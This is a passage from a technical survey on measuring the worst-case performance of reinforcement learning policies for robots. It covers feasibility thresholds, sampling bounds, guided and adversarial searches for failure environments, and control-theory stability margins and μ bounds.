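The rival's policy is the same in every row, but its safety rate falls from 100 to 65 percent. Its coverage loss stays at 0 because that measure depends only on the rival and domain randomization. FGE does lead in the real experiments, since it found safe policies where the others found none. But its safety rate covers only parameters for which at least one of the tested methods found a safe policy, and the true feasible set may be larger. Safety rates from two papers are comparable only if both use the same list of feasible parameters.

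### When one safe run is proof

The any-method rule relies on deterministic dynamics. In So and colleagues' formulation, θ fixes the starting state, and the same actions from the same state always have the same result. If one run stays safe, repeating its actions will keep the system safe again, so a safe policy exists. An unsafe run doesn't show that θ is infeasible, because a better policy might have stayed safe. A safe run shows safety only for its own length, at most 1,000 steps in these tasks, whereas the formal definition requires safety for all time.

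With random disturbances, an episode can be safe by luck. Suppose that at some θ every available policy crashes in 95 percent of episodes. If ten methods with three training runs each produce 30 policies, and each policy runs one episode there, the chance that at least one episode is safe is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. The rule would then probably count θ as feasible.

When the dynamics are random, a tester has to choose a required probability of safety and estimate the actual probability from many episodes. The paper by So and colleagues leaves random dynamics to future work. In Lanier and colleagues' tests, the wind is random at every step. One good episode would not show that a cell is feasible, so they compare average returns with the threshold λ.

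### Feasible one at a time but not together

A different policy may reach λ at each θ in the feasible set. Joint feasibility is a stronger condition that requires one policy to reach λ at every θ in the set. When the policy can't observe θ, there may be no such policy, even though each θ is feasible on its own.

Suppose a robot stands on a ledge between two rooms, and its goal is in one of them. It can't see which, and it can't climb out of a room once it has dropped in. It earns 100 in the correct room and 0 in the other, and λ = 80.

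| Policy | Goal on the left | Goal on the right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Go to the goal (if visible) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both goals are feasible, because the best response to each earns 100. But a robot that can't see the goal and goes left with probability p averages 100p for one goal and 100(1 − p) for the other, and the smaller of these is at most 50. The best possible worst-case score for such a robot is therefore 50, which is below the threshold of 80.

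If the robot can climb back and try the other room for a penalty of 30, always starting on the left returns 100 when the goal is on the left and 70 when it is on the right. Choosing the first room at random gives an average return of 85 for either goal. The two goals are then jointly feasible at λ = 80, but only for a policy that chooses at random and remembers which room it has tried.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same obstacle in terms of regret. If two environments have no optimal policy in common and the agent can't tell them apart, some expected regret remains whatever the agent does. The paper calls this irreducible regret, and it is 50 in the version without climbing back when both goals are equally likely. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) explains that, during training, an adversary that looks for high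 regret can keep returning to environments where the agent already does as well as its observations allow, and the agent then stops improving in the others.

In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) divide the gap between a tested policy and the best policy with full information into a learning gap and an information penalty. Suppose again that the two goals are equally likely, and that the robot never leaves the ledge and earns 0, which is 100 less than a robot that sees the goal. The learning gap is 50, because choosing a goal by coin toss would have earned 50 on average. The other 50 is an information penalty, which training cannot remove.

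This problem doesn't arise in So and colleagues' formulation, because their policy receives θ as an input. A single policy can then behave differently for each parameter, so parameters that are feasible separately are also feasible together. Their safety rates might not hold for a robot that has to estimate θ itself.

In Lanier and colleagues' wind tests, θ is hidden, but the policies have memory and can learn something about the wind from recent pushes. Each best response trains in a single wind, so it never has to identify it. A tested policy can therefore fall short of λ in a feasible cell because θ is hidden from it, and we can't tell from the feasible set alone how much of the shortfall this explains.

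### Thresholds from the task itself

The choice of λ matters least when a wide gap in returns separates possible tasks from impossible ones. On the invented Lava World platform of two cells by three, a robot that knows where the goal is earns at least −2 if the goal is on the platform and at most −15 if it is in the lava. Any threshold above −15 and up to −2 therefore gives the same feasible set. Lanier and colleagues chose −10, near the middle of that range. Wind strength has no such gap, so small changes in λ can move cells into or out of the feasible set.

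When there is no natural gap, Lanier and colleagues recommend deriving λ from the problem's requirements. For example, if a buyer needs the Hopper to average a speed of 1 without falling, it must earn a reward of about 2 per step, or 2,000 over a full 1,000-step episode, before subtracting the small torque penalty. The slippery floor, with a best return of 1,900, would then be outside the feasible set.

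When no requirement determines λ, it has to be tuned, though Lanier and colleagues point out that it is only one number, however many parameters the environment has.

### Scoring the worst fraction of solvable levels

Some tasks need no return threshold because the tester can check directly whether they have a solution. In the mazes and navigation tasks of Rutherford and colleagues, a level is solvable if the robot's goal is reachable. Their test then measures CVaR over solvable levels as follows:

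1. Sample 10,000 random solvable levels.
2. Run the policy for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Select the worst α percent of levels for that policy.
4. Run the policy again on those levels and report its average success rate.

The second set of runs matters because some levels score badly in the first set only by chance. If a policy's true success rate were 80 percent on every level, the 100 worst levels in the first set would show a rate of only about 43 percent. In fresh episodes on those same levels, the rate would be about 80 percent.

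In Rutherford and colleagues' navigation task, a robot half a metre wide uses a laser scanner to drive through random maps of one-metre cells. The training methods had similar success rates over all the levels. Over the worst levels, Rutherford and colleagues' method, which trains on levels the policy solves only some of the time, did better than the established methods. It also did better on the worst levels of a grid maze, where most methods had performed similarly on hand-designed test levels. When the maximum number of walls was halved, the methods still differed in the navigation task but performed very similarly in the maze. The result therefore depends on how hard the sampled levels are, even when every level is solvable.

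Rutherford and colleagues also trained a policy by choosing the levels on which it failed most often. This approach matched their own method when they sampled only solvable levels, but performed poorly when they also allowed unsolvable ones, because an unsolvable level always has the highest failure rate.

A solvability check can still miss constraints. In the version with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked separately that each robot had a path to its goal. Two robots, each half a metre wide, that had to swap ends of a corridor one metre wide would meet this condition but have no room to pass each other. As in the two-goal problem, each requirement is possible alone, but the combination may not be. Solvability also applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, so it can't be used to decide which winds are feasible for a Hopper whose return rises gradually with its speed.

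### Building tasks with a known optimum

Ouerdane and colleagues design the task around a known best response, so they don't need to estimate it. Their approach, converse optimality, starts with a chosen policy and its cost, then constructs dynamics for which that policy is optimal. The tester uses this solution only to score the learning algorithms, which have no access to it.

A small example follows their formula for quadratic costs. Let s be a system's distance from its target and a the control action, with a cost of s² + a² at each step. The designer wants the lowest possible total cost from any starting point s to be 2s². The dynamics that achieve this are

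next s = 1.225s + a,

and the optimal action is a = −0.816s, which moves the system to 0.408s. The first step costs s² + 0.667s², and the remaining steps cost 2 × (0.408s)² = 0.333s², which adds up to 2s² as intended. If θ is the starting distance and a task counts as feasible when its optimal cost is at most 20, the feasible set is every θ between −3.16 and 3.16. The tester needs no training runs to find it.

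A known optimum also shows how much a trained best response can underestimate. On one group of tasks, in which the optimal control changes abruptly, Ouerdane and colleagues compared five standard algorithms. The best of them, SAC, had an average gap of 1.05 times the optimal cost, so its cost was about twice the optimum. The worst, A2C, had a gap of 12.97 times. If a tester had used SAC's cost as the best achievable and allowed costs of up to one and a half times the true optimum, many feasible tasks could have looked infeasible. (A policy trained for a single starting point might have come closer.)

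No algorithm consistently came closest to the optimum. TD3 came closest on a simulated arm with random starting positions, while PPO came closest on the same kind of arm with fixed starting positions and on vehicles with delayed controls. A tester who has to estimate best responses could therefore train several algorithms and keep the best result for each θ.

Smaller choices also matter, such as which optimizer updates the network's weights. Ouerdane and colleagues report a case study in which two versions of PPO, differing only in their optimizer, each trained on 80 generated tasks. The variance of the cost relative to the optimum was 2.59 times as large for one version as for the other.

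The method limits realism because it derives the dynamics from the chosen solution. A tester can't take an existing robot, change only its friction and expect to know the new optimum. For tasks built in continuous time, the solution is no longer exact once the simulator divides time into steps. Ouerdane and colleagues therefore use tasks built directly in discrete time to measure distance from the optimum, and they caution that good results on constructed tasks do not show that a policy is ready for deployment.

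## How is the worst environment found?

Every search for the worst environment errs in the same direction. If a tester finds an environment where a policy's expected return is 900, the policy's worst-case average return is at most 900. But however many good results the tester collects, a worse environment may lie somewhere untested. An incomplete search therefore gives a score that is either correct or too high. (This leaves aside noise, since a few unlucky episodes can also make an estimate too low.)

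In the invented Hopper table, a tester who never tries the slippery floor gives Policy A a worst-case score of 2,400 instead of 900, putting it ahead of Policy B, whose score stays at 1,300. Searching less can raise a policy's reported score and change the ranking. Showing that the worst case is no lower than some value requires a mathematical guarantee, which control engineers can compute for some systems.

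### Grids and the gaps between their points

The simplest search tests every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. Zouitine and colleagues provide such a grid for each set of masses and frictions in their RRLS benchmark. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 environments, three give 1,000 and six give a million. Six is realistic because some RRLS tasks apply six force components to a robot's torso and legs.

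Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, 2024) ran each policy for five episodes at each of 1,000 points on a grid of environment parameters. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so testing one policy can take 5 million simulator steps, as many as they used to train it. With ten values per parameter, the same test over six parameters could take 5 billion steps.

Testing on a grid also doesn't measure performance between the grid points. Ten evenly spaced friction values from 0.1 to 3.0 include the adjacent values 1.07 and 1.39. Suppose a policy's gait resonates with the floor at frictions from 1.10 to 1.35, reducing its return from over 2,000 to 600. All ten grid values miss this band, although it covers almost 9 percent of the range. Ten random values would have a 59 percent chance of hitting it at least once.

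A tester can limit how far the true worst case might fall below the lowest grid result only by knowing how fast the return can change with friction. If the expected return changes by at most 1,000 per unit of friction, and no friction value is more than 0.16 from a grid value, the true worst case is at most about 160 below the lowest grid result. A limit on the rate of change is hard to establish for a legged robot, because a slight change in friction can turn a completed run into an early fall.

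Testing only the extreme values takes less computation but is unreliable. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) tracked the worst value of a single HalfCheetah parameter while their method, M2TD3, trained a policy. The worst value moved back and forth between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0, so for part of the training it lay inside the range.

### Random sampling and the number 459

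A tester can instead draw environments at random from Θ and report the lowest expected return among them. In the 1990s, the control theorists Tempo, Bai and Dabbene published a rule for how many draws, N, this takes:

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With that many independent draws, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no more than a fraction ε of Θ has a lower return than the lowest one found. The derivation is short:

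1. Rank all the environments in Θ by the policy's expected return, and call the lowest fraction ε the bad region.
2. A single draw misses the bad region with probability 1 − ε, so N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N.
3. If at least one draw lands in the bad region, any environment with a still lower return is also in that region. Such environments therefore make up at most a fraction ε of Θ.
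4. The statement can fail only if every draw misses. Requiring (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the rule.

For ε = δ = 0.01, the rule gives 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so the tester needs 459 draws.

| Fraction that may be worse, ε | Chance that the statement fails, δ | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 4,603 |

Making the statement ten times less likely to fail takes 50% more draws, while making the leftover region ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

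The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 459 draws are enough whether there are two parameters or sixty. This makes random sampling attractive when a grid would need a million points. But the rule limits only the size of the untested bad region, so the returns inside it can be arbitrarily low.

If the Hopper's friction and torso mass each range from 0.1 to 3.0, a square with frictions from 0.10 to 0.39 and masses from 2.71 to 3.00 covers 1 percent of the set. That square contains Policy A's worst environment, which has friction 0.2 and mass 3.0. A tester could report 2,400 for Policy A, and the statement about the other 99 percent would still be true. Smaller regions are easy to miss. If a policy fails in only 0.1 percent of the set, 459 draws have a 63 percent chance of missing every failure.

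With more parameters, a failure region can cover a sizable part of each parameter's range and still be a tiny fraction of the feasible set. If a robot fails only when each of six parameters is in the worst tenth of its range, the region is one millionth of the set. A 99 percent chance of hitting it at least once requires about 4.6 million uniform random draws.

The fraction ε also depends on how the tester draws θ. If friction is drawn evenly between 0.1 and 3.0, about 3 percent of draws are below 0.2. If the logarithm of friction is drawn evenly instead, about 20 percent are. A tester can correctly claim 99 percent coverage with either method, but the second searches slippery floors much more thoroughly.

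### Rare failures that random tests miss

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing can miss the failures of a well-trained policy. They tested five policies trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing, varying its starting pose. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 random episodes, after training on fewer than 300,000. The sample-size rule, with ε = 1/110,000 and δ = 0.05, gives about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. Random testing could therefore run for more episodes than training did and still find no falls.

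Their alternative was a guided search:

1. Collect the starting poses and outcomes from earlier stages of training, when the policy fell more often.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of a fall from each pose.
3. Draw many random poses, and run the finished policy only from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat with new random poses until the policy falls.

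This search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. In simulated driving, where the condition was the shape of the track, it found a crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Guided search works only if the finished policy fails in ways related to its earlier failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A simpler method, which reran the poses that had caused falls during training, found no falls for one of the five humanoid policies. That policy had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

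The search also helps to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues took 50 humanoid policies from different stages of training and tested them at random for 500,000 episodes. Thirty-six of the policies never fell, so the test could not rank them. When Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to choose the test poses, they selected a policy that fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

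In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues also argued for searching over environment settings, because an agent with a high average score can still fail in particular cases.

### Searching with an optimiser

Rare falls give little guidance in a search for the worst environment, because each trial records only whether a fall happened. Average returns are usually more informative. If a Hopper averages a return of 2,400 at one friction and 1,900 at a slightly lower one, it makes sense to try an even lower friction next. An optimiser automates this process, using each result to choose the next environment.

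To find the worst environment, M2TD3 trains a network to predict return from the state, the action and the environment parameters θ, then uses gradient descent to adjust θ towards a lower predicted return. This takes few simulator runs but relies on accurate predictions. Tanabe and colleagues warn that the chosen θ may differ from the true worst one because the search stopped early, the network had not finished learning, or its predictions did not match the actual returns.

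A gradient-based search can also stop at a local minimum that isn't the worst case. If the return falls to 1,300 on high-friction floors and to 900 on slippery ones, a search that starts at high friction may stop at 1,300. Running several searches from different starting points reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) searches for the worst environment without using gradients. It draws a group of candidate environments from a normal distribution, tests the policy in each, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those with the lowest returns. Because it compares many environments at once, it is less likely to get stuck in a small local minimum.

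Zouitine and colleagues used CMA-ES in Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), their 2024 method for training robust policies. IWOCS alternates between training and searching:

1. Train an ordinary policy in one environment, together with an estimate of the return it will earn from each state.
2. Combine all the policies trained so far by following, in each state, the one with the lowest estimated return.
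3. Search Θ for the environment where this combined policy earns least.
4. Stop if its return there is close to the estimate. Otherwise, train a new policy in that environment and return to step 2.

The third step poses the same problem that a tester faces with a finished policy. Zouitine and colleagues tried both CMA-ES, with six rounds of 100 candidates, and a plain grid. Averaged over 11 tasks, the policies trained with the grid had a worst-case score of 2.04 and those trained with CMA-ES had 1.88, on the scale where standard TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The grid version did better on nine tasks, tied on one and did worse on one.

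This doesn't show that the grid finds worse environments. Each search was used to train separate policies, and both sets of policies were scored on a grid. If the training and scoring grids share points, the policies trained with the grid also have an advantage, because they trained at some of the points that determine their score. A direct comparison would run both searches on the same frozen policy for the same number of episodes and compare the lowest returns they found. These tasks also suit a grid because they have only two or three parameters. Zouitine and colleagues used CMA-ES because a grid becomes too large with more parameters.

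A search can also miss part of Θ, as may have happened in their results for a humanoid with varying torso and foot mass. The worst environments they list fit a grid of ten values per parameter that starts at the lower limit and stops one step short of the upper limit. The largest values are 14.41 for torso mass and 7.21 for foot mass, while the ranges in RRLS end at 16.0 and 8.0. The starting policy did worst at the grid point where both masses were largest. If the ranges were the same, the search left out 19 percent of the set, and the return may have been lower there. When the worst result lies on the edge of the searched region, a tester should check whether Θ extends beyond it.

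### Training a new adversary against a frozen policy

When the disturbance can change at every step, the tester has to search over ways of reacting to the robot, such as pushing its foot just as the foot lands. Testers commonly freeze the robot's policy and train a second one, the adversary, to lower the robot's return.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, tested RACER, a training method that discourages the adversary from attacking a robot that is already close to falling. After training, they froze each policy and continued to optimise an adversary against it. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five training runs for RACER, RARL, and QARL, the adversarial method that RACER builds on. SAC is a standard algorithm without an adversary.

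| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| SAC (not attacked) | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but most of its leads are no larger than the spread between training runs. Training a new adversary against the frozen policy is a harder test than reusing the training adversary, because the new adversary can specialise in the finished policy's weaknesses.

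How hard the test was depends on how well the adversary learned, and Wu and colleagues don't report how long they trained it. On Cartpole-Balance, the attacked RACER, QARL and RARL policies scored almost the same as the unattacked SAC policy. They may all be very robust, or the adversary, whose force could not exceed 0.005, may have been too weak to reveal any difference. Training an adversary against the SAC policy as well would help settle this. If the SAC policy's score also stayed near 498, the test could not distinguish robust policies from ordinary ones.

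To check an adversary's strength, a tester can train it several times from different random starting points and keep the lowest result, which guards against a single bad run. The tester can also run it against a policy with a known weakness and see whether it finds that weakness. A plateau in the adversary's learning curve is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the adversary has stopped improving.

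### When static and dynamic worst cases differ

A test with static uncertainty keeps θ fixed for the whole episode, while dynamic uncertainty lets it change at every step. An adversary that may change θ can also leave it alone, so worst-case performance under dynamic uncertainty is never higher than under static uncertainty. It can be much lower. For example, suppose a robot lands on its foot and then drags it forward in each stride. Low friction makes landing difficult and high friction makes dragging difficult, so a dynamic adversary can make both difficult by changing the friction mid-stride.

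| Friction | Reward on landing | Reward on dragging | Reward per stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| High throughout | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Low on landing, high on dragging | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Over 100 strides, the static worst case is 400 and the dynamic worst case is 200.

Iyengar proved that the two coincide under two conditions. The policy must choose its action from the current state alone, without memory, and the uncertainty set must be rectangular, so that the choices for separate states are independent. The reasoning is as follows:

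1. With the policy fixed, the adversary faces a decision problem of its own, which is to choose the most damaging transition probabilities in each state.
2. In an ongoing task with discounted rewards, the most damaging choice in a state is the same on every visit, so the adversary gains nothing by varying it.
3. In a rectangular set, these choices for the separate states together form one permitted environment. A static adversary can choose that environment from the start and do just as much damage.

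The last step does not hold for friction, because no single floor has low friction on landing and high friction on dragging. The same is true of most physical parameters. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* gives the example of a pendulum described by its mass and rod length. If the set were rectangular, the rod could be long at one moment and short at the next. Zouitine and colleagues note that the MuJoCo sets used to test IWOCS are not rectangular either. A dynamic test on these robots can therefore give a lower score than a static one, even if both searches find the true worst case.

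Memory helps a policy identify a fixed θ, but if the adversary can change θ after every step, what the policy has learned may already be out of date.

The choice between a static and a dynamic test should depend on how the parameter behaves in the physical system. A robot's leg keeps its length during a run, so a static test fits, while wind gusts need a dynamic one. Other quantities change gradually, such as the mass of an aircraft as it burns fuel.

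### Limiting how fast the environment can change

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* covers gradual change by limiting each step:

‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ L.

The parameter is static when L = 0 and can jump anywhere in Θ when L is large enough. Zouitine and colleagues scaled each of three parameters to the range 0 to 1 and set L = 0.001, so crossing the full range of one parameter takes 1,000 steps, a whole episode. They trained an adversary under this limit for 5 million steps against each finished policy. They also ran the policies on the static grid of 1,000 environments. The table shows the returns of policies trained with domain randomization, averaged over ten training runs.

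| Robot | Static grid, average | Slow adversary | Static grid, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,501 | 7,247 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,170 | 4,986 | 2,211 |
| Hopper | 1,688 | 1,642 | 245 |
| HumanoidStandup | 110,940 | 109,618 | 64,887 |
| Walker | 4,611 | 4,380 | 1,318 |

The slow adversary's results are much closer to the average than to the static worst case. A changing parameter is guaranteed to be at least as bad as a fixed one when the adversary can choose where θ starts, because it can start at the worst grid point and stay there. These results suggest that this adversary could not choose the start, although a poor search could have the same effect. The adversary needs 500 steps to move one parameter from the middle of its range to its limit, and by then the robot has collected half its reward. The score therefore measures how well a policy copes with a harmful drift from a given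 start, and is not a lower bound over Θ.

The two tests can also rank policies differently. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, domain randomization beat M2TD3 by 7,247 to 5,622 against the slow adversary, but its worst-case score on the static grid was 20, compared with 2,323 for M2TD3.

A test that searches for the most harmful drift is still harder than one with a scripted drift. Zouitine and colleagues also ran tests in which the parameters moved in a straight line towards a corner of the set over 1,000 steps, about as slowly as the trained adversary moves them. On the Hopper, standard TD3 scored an average of 1,722 in these tests and 777 against the adversary.

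### Scores against a method's own training adversary

Methods such as RARL already train an adversary, so reusing it for the test takes almost no extra work. In the RRLS paper, Zouitine and colleagues tested RARL and NR-MDP, each against its own adversary. RARL's adversary applies forces to the robot's body. NR-MDP's adversary issues its own commands, and the robot carries out a weighted mixture of these and the policy's commands.

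When each policy was tested against its own adversary, NR-MDP had a higher return than RARL on four of the five robots, including HalfCheetah, where NR-MDP returned 10,990 and RARL returned −74. But on the common static grid of masses and frictions, RARL had the higher worst-case score on all five. Zouitine and colleagues caution against using the first comparison to rank the methods, because the two methods were trained on different uncertainty sets.

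Even if the sets were identical, the scores would not be comparable. An adversary that failed to learn hardly disturbs the policy it is trained against, so poor adversarial training can produce an excellent score. The policy has also adapted to this one adversary throughout training, and a new adversary might find a weakness that the old one never exploited.

A similar problem may affect part of the RACER study. Two other methods in that comparison, CAT and MixedNE-LD, trained against adversaries that acted through the robot's own controls, while the rest trained against outside forces. If the final adversaries kept these settings, the policies faced different kinds of attack. A fairer test would fix one set of permitted disturbances, use the same budget to train new adversaries for each policy within that set, and run every policy against all the adversaries.

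### Keeping the search inside the feasible set

If the score covers only feasible parameters, the search has to be limited to them from the start. Otherwise a good optimiser will quickly converge on the impossible cases. In the Hopper example, CMA-ES could spend all 600 candidates on ever stronger headwinds. Discarding them afterwards would leave no feasible candidates, and the slippery floor would remain untested.

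IWOCS may have had this problem on the Ant, where it did poorly. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that one worst case there had almost zero mass and friction, which made the robot move chaotically. Without an estimate of the best achievable return, nobody can tell whether a better policy could have performed well.

On a grid, the tester can train a best response at each point once, remove the infeasible points and reuse the result for every policy. With random sampling, only feasible draws count towards the 459. If a quarter of Θ is feasible, reaching 459 takes about 1,840 draws on average. The 99 percent then refers to the feasible set.

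Training a best response for every draw would take a lot of compute, but most draws don't need one. Any environment where the tested policy reaches the threshold λ is feasible by definition. The tester can sort the draws by the policy's return and check them from the lowest upwards, stopping at the first feasible one. Policy A's lowest return is 20, in the headwind, and training a best response there shows that the environment is infeasible at λ = 1,000. The policy's next lowest return is 900, on the slippery floor, where the best response earns 1,900, so its score is 900 after two checks. Policy B needs only one check, because its second-lowest return, 1,300, is already above λ.

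An optimiser needs feasibility information during the search. The tester can assign every infeasible candidate a very high return, like the constant C in FARR, so that the optimiser avoids it. But a constant doesn't indicate where the feasible set lies, so the search should start from several environments already known to be feasible. A classifier like the one in FGE could screen the candidates with little compute, so that the tester trains best responses only for the few that might determine the score.

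Feasibility is harder to define when parameters change during an episode. A robot may be able to hop on ice and on rubber, but be unable to avoid falling if rubber turns to ice as it lands. The sequence is then infeasible even though each floor is feasible on its own. One solution is to treat the adversary's whole rule for changing θ as a single parameter, and to call that rule feasible if some policy can reach λ against it.

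Wu and colleagues used a simpler limit, capping the adversary's force in sensitive environments so that the policy would not collapse completely. This keeps the test informative, but a cap chosen to suit current policies may exclude disturbances that a better policy could withstand.

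## How do control engineers bound the worst case?

Control engineers can sometimes prove that performance is no worse than a stated value for every setting in an uncertainty set, including untested ones. The proof requires equations for the system, which are linear in the standard theory, and a known range for each uncertain quantity. The results usually concern stability and the amplification of disturbances rather than return. A control loop is stable if its response to a brief push dies away and unstable if the response grows.

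### Stability margins

A stability margin is how much a system can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. The classical margins measure the changes in gain and phase that a loop tolerates (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020, *An Introduction to Disk Margins*). Gain is how strongly the controller's command acts on the system, and phase is how late it acts, as a fraction of a cycle. If a loop stays stable until its gain doubles, its gain margin is 2, or 6 decibels (dB).

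Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that US aviation regulations use these margins. They also warn that a loop with large gain and phase margins can become unstable after a tiny change in both at once. The disk margin, α, allows for simultaneous changes. In its symmetric form, it guarantees stability for every gain between

(2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α).

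With α = 2/3, the gain can halve or double.

A controller can be optimal for its model and still have almost no stability margin. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator combines an optimal control law with a Kalman filter, which estimates the system's state from noisy measurements. If the controller can measure the whole state directly, the control law has a guaranteed gain margin of 6 dB and a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no margins are guaranteed once the filter is added.

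Doyle's counterexample has only two state variables. The loop becomes unstable if the true gain exceeds the modelled gain by a factor of more than

1 + 1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q),

where σ is the intensity of the noise and q is the weight that the designer puts on errors in the state. With σ = q = 1, a gain error of 5.6 percent is enough. With both at 10,000, an error of 0.01 percent is enough. In each case the regulator has the lowest possible expected cost on its own model, so a good average there says nothing about nearby systems.

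### The largest amplification of a disturbance

The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which a stable system can amplify a disturbance. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give its square as

‖T‖∞² = maximum over w ≠ 0 of (Σ‖yₖ‖² / Σ‖wₖ‖²),

where wₖ is the disturbance at step k and yₖ is the output that should stay small. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, a value that the ratio may only approach.) For a linear system, the norm equals the highest gain for a steady sine-wave disturbance at any frequency. If the system has uncertain parameters, the worst-case gain is the largest norm over the uncertainty set:

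worst-case gain = maximum over θ in Θ of ‖T_θ‖∞.

The worst-case gain is the highest gain, so a search for it finds a value that is either correct or too low. The error is in the opposite direction when searching for the lowest return. An upper limit on the gain requires a proof. Lee and Lee train a policy against an adversary using a similar ratio of cost to disturbance. They point out that this gives no formal guarantee, because the ratio for one trained adversary is not a maximum over all disturbances.

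### A spring of uncertain stiffness

Consider a mass of 1 on a spring, with a damper of strength 0.4 and an outside force w. The spring's stiffness k is 1, give or take 20 percent. The position x follows

x″ + 0.4x′ + kx = w.

For a sine-wave force of frequency ω, the gain is 1/√((k − ω²)² + 0.16ω²). Its highest value over all frequencies is

1/(0.4·√(k − 0.04)), for k above 0.08.

This peak gain is 2.55 at the nominal stiffness and rises as the spring gets softer, so the worst case in the set is k = 0.8, with a gain of 2.87. A tester who tried only stiffnesses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 would report a worst-case gain of 2.70. The formula covers every stiffness in the range, so no search is needed.

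### μ and its two bounds

The structured singular value, μ, measures how close the modelled uncertainty comes to making a loop unstable. Engineers collect the uncertain elements in a matrix Δ and the rest of the loop, including the controller, in a matrix M. At each frequency,

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0).

The determinant reaches zero when the loop can sustain an oscillation on its own, which is the edge of instability. "Structured" means that Δ can contain only permitted changes, such as one real number for each uncertain parameter. If no permitted Δ makes the determinant zero, μ is 0. Engineers scale Δ so that size 1 is the full modelled range. If the highest μ over all frequencies is below 1, the loop is stable throughout that range, and 1 divided by the highest μ gives the multiple of the range that the loop can tolerate.

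The spring's stiffness is k = 1 + 0.2δ, with δ between −1 and 1. The mass returns to rest for any positive constant stiffness, so the loop reaches the edge of instability at k = 0, where δ = −5. The highest μ is therefore 1/5, and the system tolerates five times the modelled range.

With many uncertain parameters, exact calculation of μ can take too long, so software calculates two bounds:

- **Lower bound on μ:** a search finds a particular Δ that makes the loop unstable. If its size is 5, μ is at least 1/5.
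- **Upper bound on μ:** a proof shows that no Δ below a certain size can make the loop unstable. The proof often covers a wider class of changes that is easier to analyse.

A simple upper bound for the spring ignores that δ is a constant real number and allows any element Δ whose gain stays within the same limit, whatever its timing. The loop is certain to be stable if the size of Δ times the peak gain of M is below 1. That peak is 0.2 × 2.55 = 0.51, so the system tolerates at least 1.96 times the modelled range. An engineer with only these two results would know that the true multiple lies between 1.96 and 5. A sharper proof, which uses the fact that the stiffness is constant, raises the lower figure to 5.

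Part of the gap comes from the difference between static and dynamic uncertainty. Suppose an adversary softens the spring whenever the mass moves outwards and stiffens it whenever the mass moves back. These changes add energy on each swing, and the oscillation grows if they are large enough.

| What the stiffness may do | Largest change that leaves the system stable |
|---|---|
| Stay constant | 100% reduction |
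| Change at any moment | About 60% up or down |
| Act as any element with the same gain limit | 39% |

The 39 percent guarantee is correct in all three cases, but it is conservative even for a spring that changes at the worst possible moments.

The two bounds can also be very close. MathWorks' *Building and Manipulating Uncertain Models* analyses two carts joined by a spring, with both masses and the stiffness known to within 20 percent. The software proves that the loop stays stable up to 288 percent of this uncertainty and finds an unstable combination at 289 percent, with a stiffness of 1.577 and both masses at 0.423. Within the original 20 percent, the worst-case gain is between 1.0437 and 1.0731. A search alone could find the lower bound, but the upper bound is needed to show that the true worst case is at most 2.8 percent higher.

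### How much uncertainty can the controller tolerate?

Engineers can also fix the required performance and look for the largest uncertainty set over which the system meets it. Let Θ(r) be the set of parameter values within a fraction r of their nominal values. They then report the largest r for which the requirement holds everywhere in Θ(r).

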